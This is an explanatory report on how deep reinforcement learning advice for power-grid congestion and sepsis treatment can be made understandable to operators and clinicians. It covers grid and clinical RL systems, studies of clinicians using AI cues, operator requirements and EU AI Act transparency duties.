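# Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions to power grid operators and clinicians

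## What does a deep reinforcement learning system decide in a control room or a hospital, and why is it hard to explain?

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to choose actions that maximise total reward over time. Researchers first made it famous with board games and video games, and have since applied it to robots and data centre cooling. They are also developing it to advise engineers in electricity grid control rooms and clinicians who diagnose or treat patients. In this report, "operator" means either of these trained people, who makes the decision and is responsible for the outcome.

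The operator or clinician receives a recommendation, such as a switch to open or a drug to start. A neural network produces it using a great many numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of reasons. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, who build such systems themselves, call explainability a critical requirement for deployment.

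### States, actions, rewards and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) set out for the grid in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. The state is what the system observes at a given moment. On a grid it includes the loading of each line, which is the line's current divided by its limit, so a value above 1 means an overload. An action is something the system can do, such as disconnecting a line. The reward is a number that follows each action, and training adjusts the system to increase the total. Marzari and colleagues build their reward from three terms: a constant for every step the grid keeps running (weighted 1.0), a term for overloads and spare line capacity (0.5), and a penalty for costly changes to generation (0.5).

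A policy is the learned mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Its quality in a state *s* is the expected discounted return:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\right]$$

Here π is the policy the system follows from state *s* onwards, and *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at each step up to the last one, *T*. 𝔼 is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts five minutes, a reward six hours (72 steps) away counts for about half as much as the same reward now, because 0.99⁷² is roughly 0.49.

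The action value, or Q-value, is the same kind of total for one particular first action:

$$Q_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s, a) + \gamma V_\pi(s')\right]$$

where *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for that first action and *s′* is the state that comes next. In words: take action *a* now, follow the policy from then on, and add up the discounted rewards. The policy appears inside the formula, so an action value depends on what the system would do later as well as on what it does now.

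Training usually starts from poor estimates and corrects them step by step. After each action, the algorithm adds the reward it received to the discounted estimate for the next state, then moves its estimate for the previous state slightly towards that sum. A grid or a patient has far too many possible states for a table with one entry for each, so deep RL uses a neural network to represent the estimates.

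Deep reinforcement learning algorithms differ in what an operator can inspect. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common method, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, so a PPO system may have no value to display for each action.

### Learning in a simulator and learning from records

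The learning system, called an agent, improves by trying actions and observing the results. It can train on a simulated grid, where the blackouts it causes harm no one. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained one of their agents for about 40 million steps. The weakness of this approach is that the agent gets no practice with real grid conditions that the simulator omits or misrepresents.

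Nobody is allowed to try random drug doses on intensive care patients, and no simulator reproduces a critically ill patient as well as power-flow equations reproduce a grid. Developers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns only from past records. These records show what happened after the dose a doctor gave, but not what would have happened after the doses the doctor rejected. Where doctors hardly ever gave a particular dose to a type of patient, the estimated value of that dose rests on very few cases. The records also reflect doctors' reasons for choosing each dose. If the sickest patients got the most of a drug, an analysis that ignored how sick patients were would make the drug look deadly.

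### Two illustrative cases

The grid case and the patient case below are invented illustrations.

In the grid case, a transmission line has a loading of 0.97, which is forecast to reach 1.04 in 30 minutes. A deep RL system estimates the values of three actions: 41 for doing nothing, 62 for reconfiguring a substation so that power takes another route, and 58 for cutting the output of a wind farm. It recommends reconfiguring the substation. The three values are amounts of discounted reward, not probabilities or sums of money.

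In the hospital case, a patient has sepsis, organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Mean arterial pressure is 58 mmHg after two litres of intravenous fluid. The system recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, rather than more fluid.

A doctor could defend either course. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the traditional standard is to aim for a pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it stops helping (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight), and start a vasopressor if the shock persists. For a 70 kg adult, that minimum is 2.1 litres, so the patient is almost exactly at the threshold. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that most clinicians give two to three litres on average before starting a vasopressor.

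### The test beds for grids

A grid is congested when one or more lines are loaded beyond their limit, or would be after a fault. Grid companies commonly relieve congestion by paying for redispatch, which means telling some power stations to produce more and others less. Changing the grid's topology costs almost nothing by comparison. Engineers can switch a line in or out, or split a substation by connecting its lines, generators and loads to separate busbars, the metal conductors where these elements meet. Either change redistributes the current over the network.

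Choosing how to configure a power grid is difficult because there are so many possibilities. *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, on part of the 110 kV grid in the north of the Netherlands. With only seven controllable substations, there were about 200 ways to reconfigure one of them, some 15,000 topologies with two reconfigured and some 600,000 with three. A "greedy" controller, which picked the best single change at each moment, reduced the overloads in a simulated future day but could not remove them. A simple RL agent removed them all, with either two or three substations reconfigured. The test covered one scenario on a small part of the grid, but it shows why planning ahead might be worth the effort.

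Most of the research uses Grid2Op, an open-source package from the French transmission company RTE. It simulates a grid in five-minute steps, so the 30 minutes in the grid case would be six steps. In 2019 RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which has used Grid2Op since the 2020 rounds. Entrants submit controllers that must keep a simulated grid supplied without a blackout. The early rounds tested whether this was feasible. Later rounds added an adversary that disconnects heavily loaded lines without warning, or a mix of power sources that was not in the controller's training. The disconnections relate to N-1 security, the rule that a grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. In 2021 controllers also had to output a measure of their confidence.

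Few of the winners were pure neural networks. According to Viebahn and colleagues, the winning solutions combined expert rules, brute-force simulation to check candidate actions, and RL on top for planning. Zetto and colleagues note that entries without RL also reached the top three several times. After the first competition, nearly every agent followed the rule of staying passive until a line's loading passed a threshold. With the 0.98 threshold that Zetto and colleagues use in their baseline, the agent in the grid case would not yet have acted, because its line was at 0.97. An accurate explanation of such a system has to cover the rules around the network too.

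According to Viebahn and colleagues, the best agents in 2022 still failed in over 30 per cent of the competition's test scenarios. The newest results are much better, though on a smaller problem. Zetto and colleagues measured how much of a 28-day scenario each agent survived on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. An agent that did nothing survived 10.5 per cent of the scenario, while a plain DQN agent survived only 1.1 per cent. A heavily tuned PPO agent reached 91.8 per cent. An agent modelled on AlphaZero, the game-playing program that searches through simulated futures before each move, did best, at 98.43 per cent.

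Those figures are averages of the peak results from four training runs, on a grid with 14 nodes, while a national grid has thousands. Two findings from the same experiments still matter for explanation. The agent learned fastest and most steadily when it received only line loadings, so an effective agent may have fewer inputs to explain than expected. Rewarding survival alone also worked better than the more elaborate rewards, peaking at 7,937 of 8,064 steps, compared with 4,484 for a reward that combined several objectives.

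### The AI Clinician

The best-known clinical counterpart is the AI Clinician, a system for sepsis that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommends how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give, which is the decision in the patient case.

Its developers took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, an open database of anonymised records from a Boston teaching hospital. For each patient, they extracted 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and treatments, over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and divided the record into four-hour blocks. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how a clustering algorithm then grouped similar blocks into 750 states.

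Each action combines a dose category for each of the two treatments. Each treatment has five categories: no dose, and four ranges that divide the non-zero doses in the records into quarters. The system therefore chooses among 25 possible actions every four hours. It receives a reward only at the end of the record, +100 if the patient survived to 90 days and −100 if the patient died. With four-hour steps and a discount factor of 0.99, survival 18 steps away still counts for about 83 of its 100 points at the outset, so the system gives a late death nearly as much weight as an early one. To keep the policy close to known practice, the developers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the records.

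They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. The estimated value of the system's policy was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. On average, the policy used less fluid and more vasopressor. Patients in those hospitals had received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and would have received them 30 per cent of the time under the policy. The advice in the patient case follows the same pattern. But 84.5 is a statistical estimate from records of the doctors' decisions, and no patient in the study received treatment on the system's advice.

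The AI Clinician is not strictly deep reinforcement learning, because it has only 750 states and 25 actions, so a table can hold every value without a neural network. A year earlier, an overlapping group had published a deep version that dropped the fixed clusters, in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017). Their network takes a patient's measurements directly as input, and *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, describes it as a variant of DQN with the same five-by-five grid of doses. It represents the patient in finer detail, but nobody can any longer look up a state in a table and see which past patients it was based on.

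### Diagnosis as a choice of tests

Most clinical deep RL systems recommend treatment and take the diagnosis as given, as the AI Clinician does with sepsis. A smaller body of work uses deep RL to make the diagnosis. The state is the set of test results so far, and at each step the system either orders another test or stops and names a diagnosis.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, give the clearest example with real records. Their system orders laboratory panels, each at its price in dollars, and then returns a positive or negative verdict. They tried it on abnormal ferritin (a sign of disordered iron storage), acute kidney injury, and death in hospital from sepsis. Positive cases are rare in such data, and a system that always answered "negative" would be right most of the time. So they judged it by the F1 score, which combines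 the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 cannot be written as a sum of rewards over steps. Yu and colleagues got round this with a proof that the best policies for any budget are among those that maximise

$$\mathrm{TN}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{TP}(\pi) + \rho\,\mathrm{Cost}(\pi)$$

for some λ of zero or more and some ρ of zero or less, where TN and TP are the rates of true negatives and true positives. They trained policies for 190 pairs of λ and ρ, and from these a hospital could in principle pick the trade-off that it wants.

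For sepsis mortality, the system scored an F1 of 0.562 at an average cost of $90 per patient. The best conventional model, using every panel, scored 0.517 at $591. In the kidney task, which has the same full price, the arterial blood gas panel accounts for $473 of the $591, so any policy that rarely orders it would save most of the money. A fairer comparison is with conventional models that use the same two cheap panels for every patient. The best of these scored 0.502 for sepsis at $92, so choosing tests patient by patient has a real but modest advantage.

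Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet (2024) designed the system in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diagnostic Decision Pathways Using Electronic Health Records* with explanation in mind. In its anaemia task, a correct diagnosis scores +1, a wrong one −1, and a new test 0, while a repeated test scores −1 and ends the episode. The system outputs a pathway, which is a sequence of tests and results ending in a diagnosis. The researchers call such pathways self-explanatory. A doctor can check each step against her own habits, which she couldn't do with a diagnosis alone, but the pathway doesn't show why one test came before another. The patients were synthetic, and their diagnoses came from a decision tree adapted from the medical literature, so the system could at best rediscover that tree. A later paper, *Step-by-Step Guidance to Differential Anemia Diagnosis with Real-World Data* (2024),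 applies the approach to real records.

The newest work trains language models for the same job. *CDPR* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 47.42 per cent over three data sets for a model that orders examinations step by step under cost constraints, against 45.30 per cent for GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general-purpose model. The margin is only about two points, and the model still gets more than half the diagnoses wrong, so it is not yet a dependable adviser.

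*A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses RL to choose a diagnosis or a course of management rather than to order tests. It applies deep Q-learning to the output of an ordinary image classifier, with rewards from a table that dermatologists wrote. Missing a melanoma carries a heavier penalty than missing a less dangerous cancer. RL raised the share of melanomas recognised from 61.4 to 79.5 per cent. In a test, 89 dermatologists made correct diagnoses 68.0 per cent of the time unaided, 75.3 per cent with the ordinary classifier and 79.9 per cent with the RL version.

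The RL model did worse than the ordinary classifier with expert-set thresholds when choosing treatments for single lesions, mismanaging 13.4 per cent of the malignant ones compared with the classifier's 5.2 per cent. It did better in patients with many moles, where decisions interact and a doctor can safely leave some moles and monitor them.

### What is in use

As of October 2026, there is little evidence of routine use in either field. Viebahn and colleagues, several of whom work for grid companies, wrote in 2022 that RL for power systems had remained a research niche without substantial deployment. A reported exception is Grid Mind, a deep RL system for voltage control with trials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, though trials do not establish routine use. In 2025, Marzari and colleagues still listed uncertainty, physical constraints and opaque neural networks as obstacles, and the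 2026 experiments of Zetto and colleagues were entirely in simulation. GridOptions, a decision-support tool for grid topology that has reached a control room, does not use RL.

The AI Clinician's developers planned a cautious start in hospitals. They told IEEE Spectrum (*"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*) that in the first hospital trials the system would receive live data and make recommendations that the doctors would not see. The researchers would then check whether patients fared better when the doctors happened to choose the same treatment. Other teams have since run safety tests on the system, but neither those tests nor a trial with hidden recommendations can establish that patients do better when doctors follow its advice. The evidence for the diagnostic systems of Yu, Muyama and Barata is similarly limited, since it comes from stored records, synthetic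 patients and dermatologists looking at images.

### Why the advice is harder to explain than a classification

A deep reinforcement learning system's actions are hard to explain because the reasons for them lie mostly in the future. When a classifier labels a photograph of a mole as melanoma, an explanation can point to the parts of the photograph that led to the label, and a dermatologist can check them. In the TenneT test, by contrast, no single reconfiguration was enough to clear the overloads, so the case for the first switch rested partly on a second switch that nobody had yet thrown. An operator who inspects only the present state of the grid will not find that reason.

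The action value reduces all those futures to one number, which loses much of the information about them. In the grid case, doing nothing had a value of 41. If the reward were one point for every five-minute step without a blackout, and γ were 0.99, a grid that never failed would score 100. A value of 41 could then mean that the grid is certain to black out in a little over four hours, or that it has a 41 per cent chance of running indefinitely and a 59 per cent chance of failing at once. An engineer would act very differently on these two forecasts.

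The reward also may not reflect what operators or clinicians want. The AI Clinician is rewarded only for survival, but a doctor also cares about lasting organ damage and what the patient would have chosen. In the anaemia task, Muyama and colleagues treated new tests as free, which they are not in a hospital. For the grid, Marzari and colleagues chose their reward weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 by searching over candidate values. This is a sensible way to get good training, but it doesn't show how an engineer would rank a lost megawatt-hour against an overload.

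Such choices can change which action the system recommends. Suppose that, in the grid case, the penalty for lost wind energy had taken 10 points off the wind option's score and none off the substation option's. Halving that penalty without changing the policy would raise the wind option from 58 to 63, above the substation option's 62. An explanation could describe the system's calculation perfectly and still give the operator a reason she does not share. One answer is a written reward table like the one Barata and colleagues used, which lets doctors see the values and dispute them. Barata and colleagues note, however, that their table reflects physicians' preferences and leaves out patients'.

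Finally, people can usually find out whether a classifier was right, but seldom whether advice on an action was. A biopsy shows whether a mole was a melanoma, and after enough biopsies people know how far to trust the classifier and which of its explanations accompanied errors. Advice is easier to check on the grid than in a hospital, because engineers can rerun the afternoon in a simulator with a different switching action. But checking all 600,000 topologies in the small TenneT example at one second each would take about a week for a single moment, so nobody knows whether the advised topology was the best.

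A patient's treatment cannot be rerun to see whether a different decision would have worked better. A patient who recovers on a vasopressor might have done as well with a third litre of fluid, and the advice may have been right even if the patient dies. Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's advice. That is encouraging, but doctors may depart from ordinary doses when a patient is doing badly, which would produce the same pattern even if the advice had no merit.

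## What do grid operators and clinicians need to know before they act on its advice?

### A congestion decision

Grid operators already have a routine for dealing with congestion, and a deep RL system has to fit into it. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes this routine. A day-ahead study identifies likely problems and possible remedies. During the shift, the operator works with forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours. If a forecast shows a problem, she chooses a remedy from experience, enters it in a simulator by hand and checks the result. If the remedy fails, she tries another.

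Because of the N-1 rule, each check also has to cover faults that have not happened. The simulation removes the grid's elements one at a time and recalculates the flows. On the test grid, which has 14 substations and 20 lines, comparing the three options in the grid case would take 60 calculations for line outages alone. Repeating them for each of the six steps in the half-hour forecast would bring the total to 360. A computer does this quickly, but the engineer still has to judge the results.

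She also has a deadline. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, define the "last time to decide" as the latest moment at which an action can start and still take effect in time:

$$t_{\text{last}} = t_{\text{deadline}} - t_{\text{lead}}$$

The lead time is how long the action takes to work. Suppose that in the grid case it is 14:00 and the loading climbs steadily from 0.97 to 1.04 by 14:30, passing 1 at about 14:13. If reconfiguring the substation takes five minutes, the engineer has until 14:08 to read any explanation and decide. If the wind farm needs ten minutes to reduce its output, she has until 14:03 for that option. A power station that needs half an hour is already too slow. If she waits for the next forecast at 14:05, she loses the wind option and has three minutes left to decide on the substation.

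The deadline depends on how long the line can tolerate an overload. An overloaded conductor takes time to heat up and expand before protection equipment disconnects it, so operators use separate limits for short periods. If this line can run slightly above its normal limit for 20 minutes, the deadline moves to 14:33 and the engineer can wait for several more forecasts. Advice is hard to use if it doesn't include the deadline it is based on.

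Mussi and colleagues also distinguish preventive actions, which operators plan before a problem occurs, from remedial actions, which they take in real time. Suppose losing a neighbouring line would push this line to 1.15. If a quick switching action could relieve this line before it disconnects, the engineer can prepare the switch and use it only if the fault happens, which it probably never will. If the only remedy is a slow power station, she has to pay for it in advance. Cost and effectiveness also matter, and so does availability, because some equipment needs a pause between operations.

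Marot and colleagues describe an operator who faces two problems at once. At 7:00 she sees that an incident could overload lines in one area at about 9:00, and she has three possible remedies. Another incident could hit a second area at about 8:30, where the only remedy is preventive and she has a couple of minutes to decide on it. The second problem looks more urgent, but its forecast may be wrong. In the first area, waiting turns out to be best, because the 8:00 simulation shows that the problem has disappeared. Acting in one area could also weaken the other, or clash with an outage that the simulation does not yet include. A list of actions ranked by value alone would not help her decide what to do first.

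### A sepsis decision

Clinicians make intensive care decisions as a team. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) followed six teams on morning rounds in four hospitals of one academic system and interviewed clinicians afterwards. A team usually had four to ten members, including a senior doctor, doctors in training, a pharmacist, respiratory therapists and bedside nurses. Each team saw five to ten patients in about two hours, or 12 to 24 minutes each. Nurses and trainees reported on each patient and proposed a plan, the group discussed it, and a senior clinician approved it.

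Guidelines and hospital rules largely determine the first steps in treating sepsis. Clinicians told the researchers that they start antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors readily, because delay probably does more harm than overtreatment. There is less guidance on how much fluid a particular patient should get, or when to take treatment away, which one clinician in a specialised unit called "an evidence-free zone". Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Heart failure or kidney injury makes either treatment harder to give safely.

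Doctors often deal with this uncertainty by giving a small treatment and watching the response. In the patient case, where the pressure is 58 mmHg after two litres of fluid, a doctor could quickly give another 250 mL and see whether the pressure rises. One clinician said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information." The AI Clinician cannot represent this kind of test because the small dose and the patient's response would fall within the same four-hour block.

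### The questions operators ask

The engineer and the doctor are both trying to achieve what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The engineer sees a loading of 0.97, understands that strong wind is driving it, and projects an overload. The doctor sees a pressure of 58, understands that fluid is no longer helping, and projects kidney damage.

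The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed for military command and control, applies the same levels to information about a computer system. The first level covers its current state, goals and proposed action. The second covers its reasoning, and the third covers the outcomes it predicts, with their uncertainty and its own limitations. Operators' questions can be sorted in the same way:

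- What is happening, and what does the system advise? (level 1)
- Why does it advise this? (level 2)
- What will follow, how sure is it, and when does it fail? (level 3)

The action values in the grid case show only which action the system rates highest. The engineer still needs to know which lines will carry more current after the switch, and whether the grid would then survive a fault. Before her shift begins, she should learn in which situations the system fails, because that means studying its record over many cases, and she has no time to do so at 14:05.

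The evidence for the SAT model is mixed. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed experiments on it for the US nuclear industry. Greater transparency only sometimes improved performance. Any effects on situation awareness were small, and one experiment found none. Designers had also put the same kind of information at different levels of the model. The model is useful as a checklist, but it gives little assurance that answering every question will improve a decision.

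### How eight kinds of cue affected doctors' reasoning

After their hospital visits, Sivaraman and colleagues ran an experiment to study the use of AI information more closely. They divided the screen into "reasoning cues", separate pieces of information that can each influence a decision, whereas most earlier research had treated advice as something a doctor accepts or rejects.

Twenty-five clinical fellows took part in the study. They had completed their residency and were beginning to make treatment decisions on their own. Each worked through four difficult sepsis cases from real records, thinking aloud as if preparing for rounds. Three of the cases each came with a different AI screen, and the other had none. There were seven screens in total, so each pairing of a case with a screen produced only five or six decisions.

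The cues were statistics about the 100 past patients that a neural network found most similar to each case. None came from a reinforcement learning policy, so the results show what information doctors use but not how well a system could explain its own policy to them.

| Cue | What the screen showed | Main influence on the fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent features | Up to three features typical of similar patients | None observed |
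| Unusual features | Features that set the patient apart | Prompted them to resolve conflicting signs |
| Risk score | How often similar patients died in hospital or, in another version, later received vasopressors | A high or low score confirmed a plan; a middling one encouraged a small test treatment |
| Difference in risk between plans | Whether outcomes differed with the treatment given | A difference helped them choose or raised doubts; no difference left them free to follow their habits |
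| Frequency of a plan | How often other clinicians had chosen it | A common plan reassured them; a rare one made them reconsider |
| Consensus | Whether one plan appeared in over 60% of similar cases | Consensus swayed close choices; its absence suggested that several plans were reasonable |
| Mention of a plan | The option itself | Put it among the plans they considered |
| Recommended plan | The option presented as best | They accepted it, adapted it or rejected it with reasons |

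Merely mentioning a treatment may prompt clinicians to consider it. For a man in his seventies with worsening breathing, every AI screen mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Twelve of the 19 fellows who saw these screens considered diuretics, and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. With groups this small, a gap at least as wide would arise by chance about 7 times in 100, so the result is only suggestive. It still gives developers a reason to choose carefully which alternatives they list, even when the screen recommends none of them.

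The unusual-features cue worked by drawing attention to a contradiction in one woman's records. It flagged her history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason not to give her more fluid, but her notes said that a recent scan had found no current disease. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag looked further, decided that the disease had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the flag seemed to support. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre.

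Information about what other doctors had done swayed the fellows, which is not always good. One fellow wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, saw that hardly anyone had done so, and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. In the case of a woman in her eighties, every fellow who saw that most clinicians had withheld vasopressors gave fluid, whereas the doctors who treated her had given diuretics. This shows how information about one treatment can influence the choice of another, though it doesn't prove the fellows wrong.

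A cue that showed no difference between plans could also mislead. One fellow concluded from it that any choice would have been fine. But suppose 50 similar patients received each plan, and 10 died under the first and 15 under the second. The ten-point difference in mortality would not be statistically significant, but it would matter a lot if it were real. The screen should show whether there is evidence that two treatments work equally well or too little evidence to compare them.

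Fellows rarely accepted advice that contradicted their first assessment, and did so only after finding a new explanation for the patient's condition. All six who saw a recommendation to withdraw the second vasopressor from the man with worsening breathing agreed with it, but most of the fellows already leaned that way. Another fellow was surprised that patients did best with neither fluid nor vasopressors. She reasoned that a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure, but still gave some fluid and planned to stop if the patient improved. Disagreeing with the advice could also help. One fellow identified a possible kidney complication of liver failure while explaining why they rejected advice against vasopressors. People can also find reasons to follow bad advice, so experiments with deliberately wrong recommendations are needed.

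The clinicians valued cues most when they had to use their own judgment. They saw little use for new information when they already had a protocol to follow, although they welcomed confirmation that they were following it. For difficult cases, they wanted what one fellow called "true data", meaning concrete results from similar patients or identifiable studies. Some wanted to see unusual features only after forming their own impression, or when a patient was not improving.

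Cues also had to match the doctor's aim. One fellow considered death the right outcome to predict, while another was thinking about how to get patients off vasopressors. Fellows disliked seeing options that no reasonable doctor would choose. They were also frustrated when fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received a plan they liked, which left the system with too little data on it. Better screen design cannot fix this lack of data, because the evidence is missing from the records.

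The study did not measure whether any cue improved decisions. It involved fellows working online from records, and more experienced doctors may reason differently.

### What network operators asked for

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Its requirements came from workshops and use cases developed with network companies, including RTE and TenneT. These requirements show what the companies want from a system, which is weaker evidence than watching operators use one.

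*AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for grid operators that warns of congestion in advance, gives a confidence level with each alert, and sends few enough alerts for operators to keep their concentration. The assistant should also warn them when a situation is outside its limits. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) adds that each recommendation should include its predicted effect. The operator can then accept the recommendation, ask for more information or an explanation, or explore and simulate other actions. The fellows similarly valued help in testing plans they were already considering.

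Before the project began, Marot and colleagues argued that an assistant should show the probable cause of any uncertainty as well as its size. The cause affects what the operator does next. If the wind forecast is poor, waiting for a better one may help, provided the deadline for deciding has not passed. If a measurement is missing, she may need to call the substation. She could not distinguish these cases from a confidence score of 70 per cent alone.

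Operators also wanted messages to be shorter and easier to dismiss under pressure. Some operators run many simulations while others rely more on expertise, and the assistant should adapt to how each one works. After an action, it should report how the grid responded. Operators seldom get this feedback, and it could help them keep skills they would lose by just following recommendations.

The clinicians had little use for advice on standard decisions, whereas Marot and colleagues suggest using AI for routine grid tasks first to build trust. The difference probably lies in the work involved. Automating a routine grid study can save the time spent on many manual entries and simulations, but a doctor who already knows that a patient needs antibiotics gains nothing from being told.

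Later work from the project covers more than single recommendations. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue that operators need an accurate understanding of the network, the AI, their own habits and how their decisions affect colleagues. In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster examine how operators' needs change with the time horizon. They point out that current tools, including GridOptions, only deliver advice and context and don't let operator and system refine a plan together.

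### Acting, reviewing and approving

The engineer who must decide by 14:08 needs different information from the investigator who examines the incident a month later. Skraaning and colleagues call the engineer's need comprehensibility, meaning that operators must be able to understand and predict what the automation does. The investigator needs traceability, which lets companies and regulators find out how and why a failure happened.

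An investigator needs the measurements exactly as the system received them, including any errors, as well as the forecast and the policy version. The record should also contain what the screen displayed, what the operator simulated, and when she acted. An explanation generated later from corrected measurements may describe a decision the system never made.

The engineer who approves the system needs evidence about its behaviour across many situations, because a convincing explanation of one switching action at a substation would tell her little about its other decisions. Mussi and colleagues, in the paper that defines the "last time to decide", argue that control-room operators may not need to understand the algorithm if its actions are safe. Technical staff and policy-makers may need to know how its configuration affects performance. This division of labour works only if the approving engineer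 has tested the system thoroughly, including with faulty measurements and rare faults.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the people in control lack information that others have. MCAS, an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down, contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails between developers and the regulator as evidence that Boeing deliberately designed it to work unseen. Investigators could reconstruct its commands afterwards, but the crew in the first crash had manuals that did not mention MCAS.

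The working group for IEEE P7001, a technical standard on transparency, defined five groups with separate needs: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the public. Legal duties add requirements for some of these groups.

### Where the two settings differ

The largest difference is that only the grid engineer has a simulator. If a recommendation comes with a simulation she can rerun, she may need little further argument. A doctor has to rely on similar patients, physical examination and the response to small doses. But examining the patient may also reveal something that never reaches the record.

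Grid operators and clinicians also work in teams differently. Grid operators may have to coordinate with other control centres and field crews, and operating rules specify a lead operator in advance. An intensive care team can discuss a plan at the bedside, where a nurse or pharmacist may object before the senior clinician approves it.

| Need | Grid control room | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | Line loadings, switch positions, N-1 problems and missing data | Vital signs, treatment so far, trends and conflicting signs |
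| What does the system advise, and why? | The action, the overload it addresses and the last time to decide | The treatment, its aim and how it compares with the team's plan |
| What will follow? | Loadings over the next few hours, with and without a fault | The expected response, and what should prompt a change of plan |
| How sure is it? | Confidence, the cause of any doubt and whether waiting will reduce it | How many similar patients had the treatment, and their outcomes |
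| When does it fail? | Conditions missing from training, with a warning when they occur | Conditions that the model omits, such as some complications of liver failure |
| Time available | Minutes to hours, depending on the deadline and lead time | Often minutes at first; about 12 to 24 per patient on the rounds observed, with later reassessment |
| Trusted simulator | Yes, for power flows | No equivalent; examination and small test doses help |
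| Teamwork | Other control centres and field crews, with a lead operator | Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and therapists, with senior approval |
| Information outside the system | Unrecorded outages, local events and reports from field crews | Direct contact with the patient and family |

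## What transparency does the law require?

The law covers only some of these needs. The most detailed rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 European Union regulation that places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. Some technical papers incorrectly say that they already apply.

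The Act places duties on companies and institutions. A "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer", such as a grid company or hospital, uses the system. The Act's term "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, not the engineer or doctor who makes the decision.

### When a grid controller is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI. As SpringLex reproduces it, the entry on critical infrastructure covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in the supply of electricity. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, lawmakers included these systems because a failure could endanger many people and seriously disrupt society and the economy.

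The Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose, as stated by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that only improves efficiency or convenience does not count. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this exclusion does not apply if the system's failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore could not avoid the rules by selling a grid controller as a way to save redispatch costs if its mistakes could cause a dangerous blackout.

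A deep RL controller that switches lines by itself to prevent overloads would very probably be high-risk. It is less clear whether a system that only advises an engineer would be. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples for electricity grids. One system is high-risk because it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution or grid stability. Two others are not high-risk: one predicts outages and warns the control centre, and the other flags anomalies for a human to check. It is hard to see how the first example differs from the last.

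None of the examples is a congestion adviser. The Commission excludes the outage warning partly because the operator makes the decision and has other safeguards, which is also true with a congestion adviser. But the Commission also reasons that a false warning would not itself cause an outage, whereas a bad recommendation to reconfigure a substation could cause one if the engineer followed it. Developers of congestion advisers would be wise to assume that their systems are high-risk.

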